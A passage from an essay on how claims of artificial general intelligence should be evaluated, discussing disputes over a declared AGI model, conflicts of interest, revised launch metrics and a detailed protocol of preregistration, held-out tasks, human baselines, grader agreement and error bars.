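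Marcus called Huang's announcement "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". His complaint that it didn't define AGI would be fair even if Astra were an AGI. But his own standard is also uncertain. Together with Quattrociocchi and colleagues, he has argued that AGI means real-world flexibility rather than benchmark performance. He has also co-written a definition with numerical scores and agreed on a list of ten tasks for his bet with Brundage.

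Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, uses the ten tasks to make the "well-educated adult" of the scored definition concrete. The list is older than that definition and some of its tasks are harder, so combining the two makes AGI look further away than the scored definition does. The same article quotes the economist Basil Halperin as saying we have "absolutely" not achieved AGI. As an example, he says an AI needed three hours of supervision to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify, but he was using GPT-5.6, not Astra.

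Forrester did write down its criteria, a year before Astra, so its "yes" is easier to check than Huang's. Its definition requires a system to act across domains, but its first stage, "competent AGI", requires only effective work in a specific domain under close supervision. Many people who deny that Astra is an AGI would agree that it can do that, but would object to calling it "general".

### Interests on both sides

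Huang's company makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and he promised 400,000 more in his post, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang clearly does, since excitement about AI helps sell chips, although Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the next trading day. OpenAI also benefits if customers and investors believe it has reached AGI first. Yet on the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns, so we can't predict what people will say from their employers' interests alone.

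Critics have positions to defend too. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling (making models larger and training them on more data) had failed to produce AGI. Later that year he called language models only a "dress rehearsal" for AGI, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). His reputation would suffer if people came to accept Astra as an AGI.

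Marcus's first reaction was more generous. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, Physics Forums contributor gleem quotes him as saying that Astra looks "pretty impressive" and that multiple reports suggest a genuine advance. Marcus also found it "extraordinarily vindicating", because he had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic models of the world. ARC Prize did observe Astra describing the games in its own compact notation, with logical rules for how objects behave. But Astra also came from OpenAI's largest training run, so supporters of scaling can claim the same result as evidence for their view. Deciding between the two claims would require finding out how much the symbolic models and the scale of training each contributed.

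ARC Prize also has a stake. It exists to measure the gap between human and artificial intelligence, asks for donations to continue, and would have less to do if the gap closed. Even so, it published results very favorable to Astra.

Someone's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, but does not show that it is false. OpenAI's complaint about the Standard harness was self-serving, since the harness made its models look bad. But OpenAI published the settings it had changed, and ARC Prize then ran Astra with and without those changes and confirmed that the harness made a large difference. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

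The Next Web reports that a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that OpenAI had changed five published metrics. It changed Astra's hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% and back. It also lowered the score of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on the hard mathematics problems from 87.8% to 78%, then raised it to 83%. Reuel and Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves.

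The change in Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on the final page, may have an innocent explanation. ARC Prize measured the lower score with the adapter at maximum reasoning. The higher score matches the result at the high setting, and OpenAI says it reports the best score at any setting. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which builds AI benchmarks, told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because developers are still adjusting the model, the harness and the grading. He suggests requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

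## An evaluation design that separates results from interpretation

Vincent Sunn Chen suggests asking companies to explain every revised figure, but this helps only once there is a figure to revise. Testers can avoid more of these disputes by deciding, before they see any answers, what they are claiming, what would refute it, and what they will call the result. The table lists nine steps in order, with the faulty inference each one prevents.

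| Step | Faulty inference it blocks |
|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and the result that would refute it | The model did something impressive, so it confirmed a hypothesis |
| 2. Fix the definition's parameters | The model is an AGI in one sense, so it is an AGI in another |
| 3. Draw tasks at random within each domain from a stated population | The model did well on chosen tasks, so it would do well on all of them |
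| 4. Keep the tasks secret | The model gave the right answer, so it didn't remember it |
| 5. Log every attempt | The model's best answer is its usual answer |
| 6. Test people under the same conditions | The model beat a published human score, so it beats people |
| 7. Report uncertainty | One score is higher, so one system is better |
| 8. Have outsiders check the tasks and the grading | The developer counted the answer as correct, so it was correct |
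| 9. Publish the results before any label | The result is that the model has general intelligence |

Official guidance covers only some of this. In early 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on draft advice about benchmarks. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes the interpretation of results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) reviewed published recommendations and found that far fewer cover how to run an evaluation than how to disclose it.

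### Fixing the claim

Psychologists *preregister* a study by depositing a time-stamped plan before they collect data, and some AI researchers now do the same. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass marks, exact prompts and judging programs before testing three models. The researchers worried that criteria written in ordinary language are easy to reword once the answers are known. If they later find a flaw in a criterion, they leave the registered file unchanged. Preregistration does not fix the study's small sample, however. Each model had five trials in each imaginary world, and even five passes out of five would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

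A plan is useful even when researchers depart from it, because readers can see what difference the change made. *IatroBench* (2026) is a preregistered test of what language models leave out of medical answers. The researchers planned to exclude empty answers, but they gave GPT-5.2's empty answers a score of 4 for harmful omission. They report that under the original rules their first prediction held for five of the six models, but not for GPT-5.2 (p = 0.08).

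*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) has a stricter rule. Its plan reserved certain words for confirmed claims and made every claim "descriptive only" after any recorded departure from the plan. The researchers departed from it in their fourth study, so they give no verdict on that study. Under a similar rule for AGI claims, a developer that changed the test could still publish all its scores but could not call them a confirmation.

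Preregistration is harder to trust when the model is already available, because researchers could run the test privately, adjust the prompt until the result looks good, and only then register the plan. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the plan and then running it on the next eligible model to come out, since nobody can adjust a prompt to a model that doesn't exist yet. Between August 2025 and May 2026, the median wait for a new model would have been about ten days.

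They tried this on two tasks where they knew the true answer and any effect would be false. In one, language models judged whether AI had written peer reviews from 2020. The researchers presumed that people had written them all, because the reviews predate widely available public language models. In the other, models judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the second day was lower half the time. The researchers tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. In the part of their own study that they had preregistered, the false effect did not recur in six of seven cases.

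The diary result probably reflects luck more than prompts. The threshold for a false effect was 53%, and by my count 44 of 184 valid runs, or 24%, reached it. If false effects occurred independently across models, about 76% of those found on one model would disappear on the next, which is close to the observed 73%. It is still worthwhile to stop researchers from reporting lucky results as findings, and this is a large part of what preregistration is for.

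To test a claim that a particular model is an AGI, it is better to use new tasks than to wait for the next model, since a stronger successor might pass a test that this model would have failed. Developers can first adjust prompts and tools as much as they like on a practice sample, so that a poor setup doesn't hide what the model can do. They then freeze everything, and someone else draws the tasks for the real test.

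### Choosing and guarding the tasks

Burnell and colleagues give five rules for the tasks in a test of general intelligence:

- *Targeted*: each task isolates a particular ability, so that a failure shows which one is weak.
- *Held out*: the developers have not seen the tasks.
- *Independently verified*: a third party audits both the tasks and the results.
- *Varied in difficulty for people*: some tasks are easy for humans, because these can still be hard for AI.
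- *Varied in format*: the tasks mix, for example, multiple-choice with open questions, and single-step with multi-step problems.

The first rule conflicts with drawing tasks at random from real work. Answering a letter to a legal-advice charity requires reading, reasoning, knowledge of the law and some sense of what the client is afraid of. If a system answers badly, the failure doesn't show which of these it lacked. A puzzle that isolates reasoning can show whether reasoning was the problem, but it isn't a task from real work. A developer therefore needs random draws from real work to support claims about the tasks a system can do, and targeted puzzles to support claims about its abilities. Burnell and colleagues likewise say that cognitive tests cannot replace testing a system on the work its users will give it.

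Test questions are hard to keep secret, because sending them to a commercial model also sends them to the company that runs it. The safest approach is to use each question once and then draw a fresh sample from the same population. A government body can also hold the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a program that tests models on data they have not been exposed to, starting with models that handle both images and text.

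### Testing whole systems

Burnell and colleagues chose to test a system together with its tools, which makes some results hard to interpret. In their example, a test of memory for historical events measures how well the system searches if it has access to the internet. Turning search off would make it a memory test again, but the results would no longer describe the product people use. They leave the choice open for each test, and ask only that people taking the test get the same tools as the system.

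Giving people the same tools complicates the comparison, because anyone with an ordinary browser can open a chatbot. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether language models can build AI agents, explicitly let its human participants use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8 and compared them with an automated system that used the same model. This is a fair way to find out what a person adds to the model, but it does not show how well people do without AI.

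Another drawback is that the result applies only to one version of the system. A developer can change the search tool or the model without changing the product's name. The physics team partly addressed this by having its software check the model's identity after every call and stop if it had changed. Testers can also run the system with and without its tools and publish both scores, as ARC Prize did with its two harnesses for GPT-6 Astra. Each score then belongs to a named system, so nobody has to decide which score is the "real" one.

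### People as the standard

Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the US) as their comparison group because many real situations require knowledge that people gain through schooling and by adulthood. These adults should get the same instructions, examples, response format and tools as the system.

Few studies manage this, but *GAIN* (2026), a test of workplace decisions, comes close in the instructions it gave people. Seven people judged each of its 1,200 scenarios, giving 8,400 human decisions. They read the same text as the models, and the only difference was that people chose an answer with a button. The researchers excluded anyone who failed attention checks. Participants had to be at least 23 and have work experience, so they were not a sample of all adults.

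The definition of "human performance" can matter as much as the sample. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) reports a study of 517 people, with 20 attempting each problem. The researchers thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort, so they defined human performance as the 80th-percentile score on each problem. By this standard, a system that did better than 70% of people on every problem would still be below human level. The choice is defensible, but a reader who saw only a chart with a bar labeled "human" would probably assume it showed the average.

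Borrowing human scores from older studies is cheaper but riskier. *CogArena* (2026), which gives AI agents psychology experiments, calculated 24 of its 31 numerical human baselines from data the original researchers released. In its visual recognition test, the new images are probably easier than the original photographs. People would probably beat the old human score on them too, so the agents look better than they should. The researchers plan to test people on their own version of all ten tasks.

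*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, would reveal such differences. Under this standard, developers should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference from the AI's conditions. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports with the standard and found that the reports included many of the recommended details inconsistently and omitted a few entirely.

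### Graders and error bars

When people or language models grade open answers, the test also needs a check that they agree. As the Remote Labor Index showed, raw agreement is misleading when most verdicts are the same. Suppose two graders each pass 90% of answers. If they did so at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 91% of the time, they have covered only half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

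(0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

Caban surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no statistic of this kind. He chose the papers to illustrate different types of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. He proposes a minimum of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for safety or fairness scores, and 0.80 for scores that decide whether a company may deploy a system. The two higher thresholds are his own. The graders in the example would not meet even the minimum for exploratory work.

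A score also needs an error bar. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for calculating error bars, notes that researchers have mostly reported scores without them. The calculation depends on what the score is meant to describe. In a 2026 report, NIST estimates *generalized accuracy*, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions that a benchmark represents. Claims about general intelligence always concern this wider population. According to Executive Gov, generalized accuracy can differ from accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and must be calculated separately.

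A common mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same question as independent. Suppose testers ask a system 300 questions five times each, which gives 1,500 answers. A system that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. If the correlation between answers to the same question is 0.6, the 1,500 answers give about as much information as 441 independent ones, because 1,500 / (1 + 4 × 0.6) = 441. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST tested a method that separates the different sources of variation, and says it often estimates uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

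Error bars leave out some of the most important sources of uncertainty. Burnell and colleagues list the quality of the tasks, the construct validity of the test, and randomness in the system's answers. Repeated runs help to measure only the last. Caban reports a study of a customer-service test in which agents' success rates differed by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. An error bar based on only one customer model would not have shown that difference.

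### One claim, rewritten

"The model shows general intelligence across mathematics, law and medicine" is not yet a claim that anyone can test. It doesn't specify the tasks, the people or the required success rate, and even perfect scores in three domains would not establish the ability to do almost all human tasks. A developer could test this claim instead:

*On its first attempt and without human help, version 4 of the system, with its built-in web search, gives acceptable answers to more than 80% of written requests in each of three populations. These are questions that students sent to a university's mathematics help desk, requests to a legal-advice charity, and questions from patients of a group of clinics, all from the three months before the test. In each domain it also outperforms the average adult in the comparison sample.*

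The developer has to defend the choice of 80%, and a clinic might reasonably require much more. An outside organization removes names from the requests and draws 300 at random in each domain. Mathematicians, lawyers and doctors write the grading rules before anyone sees an answer. Two people grade each answer without knowing whether it came from the system or a person, and their chance-corrected agreement has to reach 0.80.

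The system passes a domain only if it succeeds on at least 254 of the 300 requests. A system with a true success rate of 80% would do so less than 2.5% of the time. A system with a true rate of 90% in every domain would pass all three more than 99% of the time, but one with a true rate of 85% in every domain would pass all three only about 22% of the time, even though the claim would be true. With 1,000 requests per domain, and the pass mark raised to match, the 85% system would pass all three about 95% of the time. A developer that expects its system to be close to the threshold should use the larger sample.

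The system might answer ordinary requests correctly by following familiar templates. The experts therefore take another 100 requests per domain and change one fact in each so that the right answer changes. In a letter about an eviction, for example, the tenant might now have received the notice a day too late. The system must also succeed on at least 254 of these 300 altered requests.

For the comparison, a representative sample of 280 adults with at least an upper secondary education answer 30 requests each, so each of the 1,200 requests gets seven human answers. The adults can use the same search tool for as long as they like, but they can't use a chatbot. The table shows a hypothetical result.

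| Part of the test | The system's successes | Success rate (95% interval) | Average person | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 285 of 300 | 95% (92–97%) | 61% | Yes |
| Law | 270 of 300 | 90% (86–93%) | 44% | Yes |
| Medicine | 246 of 300 | 82% (77–86%) | 51% | No |
| Altered requests | 231 of 300 | 77% (72–81%) | 50% | No |

The claim fails because, although the system's score in medicine is above 80%, the sample doesn't rule out a true rate of 77%. The system's average over the three domains is 89%, but the developer had said in advance that an average wouldn't count.

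The human scores help to explain the last row. The system's score fell from 89% on ordinary requests to 77% on altered ones, while people's scores fell only from 52% to 50%. Since the altered requests were not much harder for people, the system's larger drop is some evidence that it was partly relying on familiar cases. Without the human scores, someone defending the system could have argued that its score dropped because the altered requests were harder.

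The developer can still report that the system did far better than the average adult in all three domains. A critic can reply that patients consult doctors, not average adults, so the claim should have used doctors as the standard. Both are interpretations of the same table, and a reader can judge them separately from the numbers. To make this easier, the developer could publish the table and the full log first, then its argument about general intelligence in a second document. Before the test, it could also ask critics what they would conclude if the system passed.

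### Predicting success on other tasks

The clinics' sample supports a claim about the requests those clinics receive, but not about surgery, tax law or chess. To predict performance on other tasks, researchers need to know what the tasks have in common. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes rating every question from 0 to 5 or more on how much it requires each of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds but 0 for quantitative reasoning.

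The dataset contains 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated every question using written descriptions and examples of each level. Five people also rated a sample. They agreed with each other fairly well, and their consensus had an average correlation of 0.86 with GPT-4o's ratings.

They then tested 15 language models and estimated each one's ability on every scale. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, they used only questions whose demand for that knowledge was at least as high as any other demand. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate at each level, much as METR does with task length, and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B, this was 4.3.

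Unlike an average score, this number barely depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the natural-science questions correctly. If the researchers had repeated the hardest questions many times, its average score would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3, because its success rate at each level would have stayed the same.

For prediction, they trained a simple program for each model to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings and a rating of how easy the answer was to guess. They measured the program's accuracy by *AUROC*, the probability that it gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

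| What the program had to predict | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from tasks left out of its training | 0.81 |
| Questions from whole benchmarks left out of its training | 0.75 |

The last row is the most relevant to claims about general ability. The ratings still help predict success on unfamiliar benchmarks, but in about a quarter of such pairs the program ranks the failure at least as high as the success. A language model trained to predict success from the text of the questions did as well as the program on familiar tasks but much worse on new benchmarks.

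*ADeLe*, a Microsoft post about the research, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. In the preprint, GPT-4o's AUROC is 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.85 on new ones. AUROC isn't the percentage of correct predictions, so "88% accuracy" could mislead readers.

The available questions also limit the method. All were text, only about 300 measured understanding of other minds, and few required an agent to act. Few were hard enough to make the best models fail. Predictions on new benchmarks got worse mainly for the reasoning models, whose AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhou and colleagues expect that covering more combinations of demands would improve the predictions, but they haven't shown this yet.

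For the rewritten claim, such ratings could show why the system missed the threshold in medicine. If it failed mostly on requests that required more medical knowledge than its measured level, we would expect similar failures in veterinary medicine. If it also failed on requests well within its measured abilities, the profile would be incomplete, and we should trust its predictions less.

These scales do not yet have a clear human reference point. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want each level to correspond to a share of the world's population. If each level cuts the share of people who can answer a question to a tenth, one person in ten could answer at level 1 and one in a hundred at level 2. Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world, so they used a language model to adjust the results of existing tests,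 such as international school exams, for age, education and other differences. They checked the method by predicting the scores of whole samples from those of subgroups, and report low errors for the best versions. This is reasonable evidence that the method works for people like those who took the tests, but weaker evidence that it works for the many adults who have never taken a similar test.

### Cost, saturation and training for the test

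This protocol would be expensive for a university team, but not for a company trying to convince investors that it has built an AGI. In the imaginary test, two graders would each judge 1,200 answers from the system and 8,400 from people. At five minutes per judgment and $60 an hour, grading would cost $96,000. Paying 280 participants $25 an hour for three hours would add $21,000, bringing the total to $117,000. Collecting two human answers per request instead of seven would reduce the total to about $42,000.

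Choosing questions more carefully could reduce the cost further. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the same ability profiles from a smaller version of their collection that left out most questions with redundant demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings to choose smaller test sets. However, a set chosen this way is not a random sample, so it can describe a system's profile but can't directly give the system's success rate on a clinic's requests. For long agent tasks that cost $1,000 each, like the iPhone app, 300 tasks per domain may be too expensive, in which case the developer has to run fewer tasks and make a weaker claim.

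Rapid saturation is a problem for benchmarks that rank models, because they can't distinguish between systems that all score near 100%. It is much less of a problem for a claim with a fixed threshold, because if every new system passes the test of mathematics, law and medicine, the claim is true of all of them. Researchers who want to know which system is best still need harder tasks. A high score today also doesn't exhaust the supply of test questions, because patients will send the clinics new ones next month.

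Fresh samples prevent developers from memorizing answers, but developers could still train on requests like those from the three populations. After such training, the system might answer 95% of clinic questions well, and the claim about those questions would be correct. But the result would be weaker evidence of general ability, because the three domains would no longer be representative of other domains. One remedy is to list twenty domains in advance and have an outside organization choose three by lottery after the developer has frozen the system. Preparing for all twenty would bring the system closer to the breadth that the test is meant to measure.

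### Surveys as exploration

The most serious drawback of fixing everything in advance would be missing unexpected discoveries, such as GPT-4's repair of the unicorn drawing. Researchers can avoid this by exploring first and testing afterwards.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a study of how different AI models represent information, calls an analysis *exploratory* if it had no decision rule fixed in advance, and *post hoc* if the researchers formulated the statement after seeing the result. It also lists every preregistered prediction that failed. Researchers could legitimately label a capability survey exploratory. They would then not need a random sample and could follow up whatever interested them.

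A good survey ends with hypotheses. Bubeck's team might have proposed that GPT-4 can find and repair a missing part in most short drawing programs it has never seen. To test this, artists could write 300 new programs, each of which would then have a randomly chosen part removed. GPT-4's failed poem suggests a hypothesis about a weakness, that it fails at tasks in which the end constrains the beginning. To test that, other writers could create recipes, timetables, chess problems and poems with this constraint. If GPT-4 failed at the poems but solved the rest, its difficulty would be with verse rather than planning.

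Surveys also help to choose domains, because a random sample cannot include a kind of task that nobody put on the list.

The tasks that suggested a hypothesis can't also confirm it. If a researcher tries 50 kinds of puzzle and the model does well on three, those three will look like strengths even if the results were all luck. Testing the model on new puzzles of the same three kinds would show whether the strengths are real. If researchers also recorded how many kinds of puzzle they tried, including the dull ones, others could better decide which hypotheses are worth testing properly.
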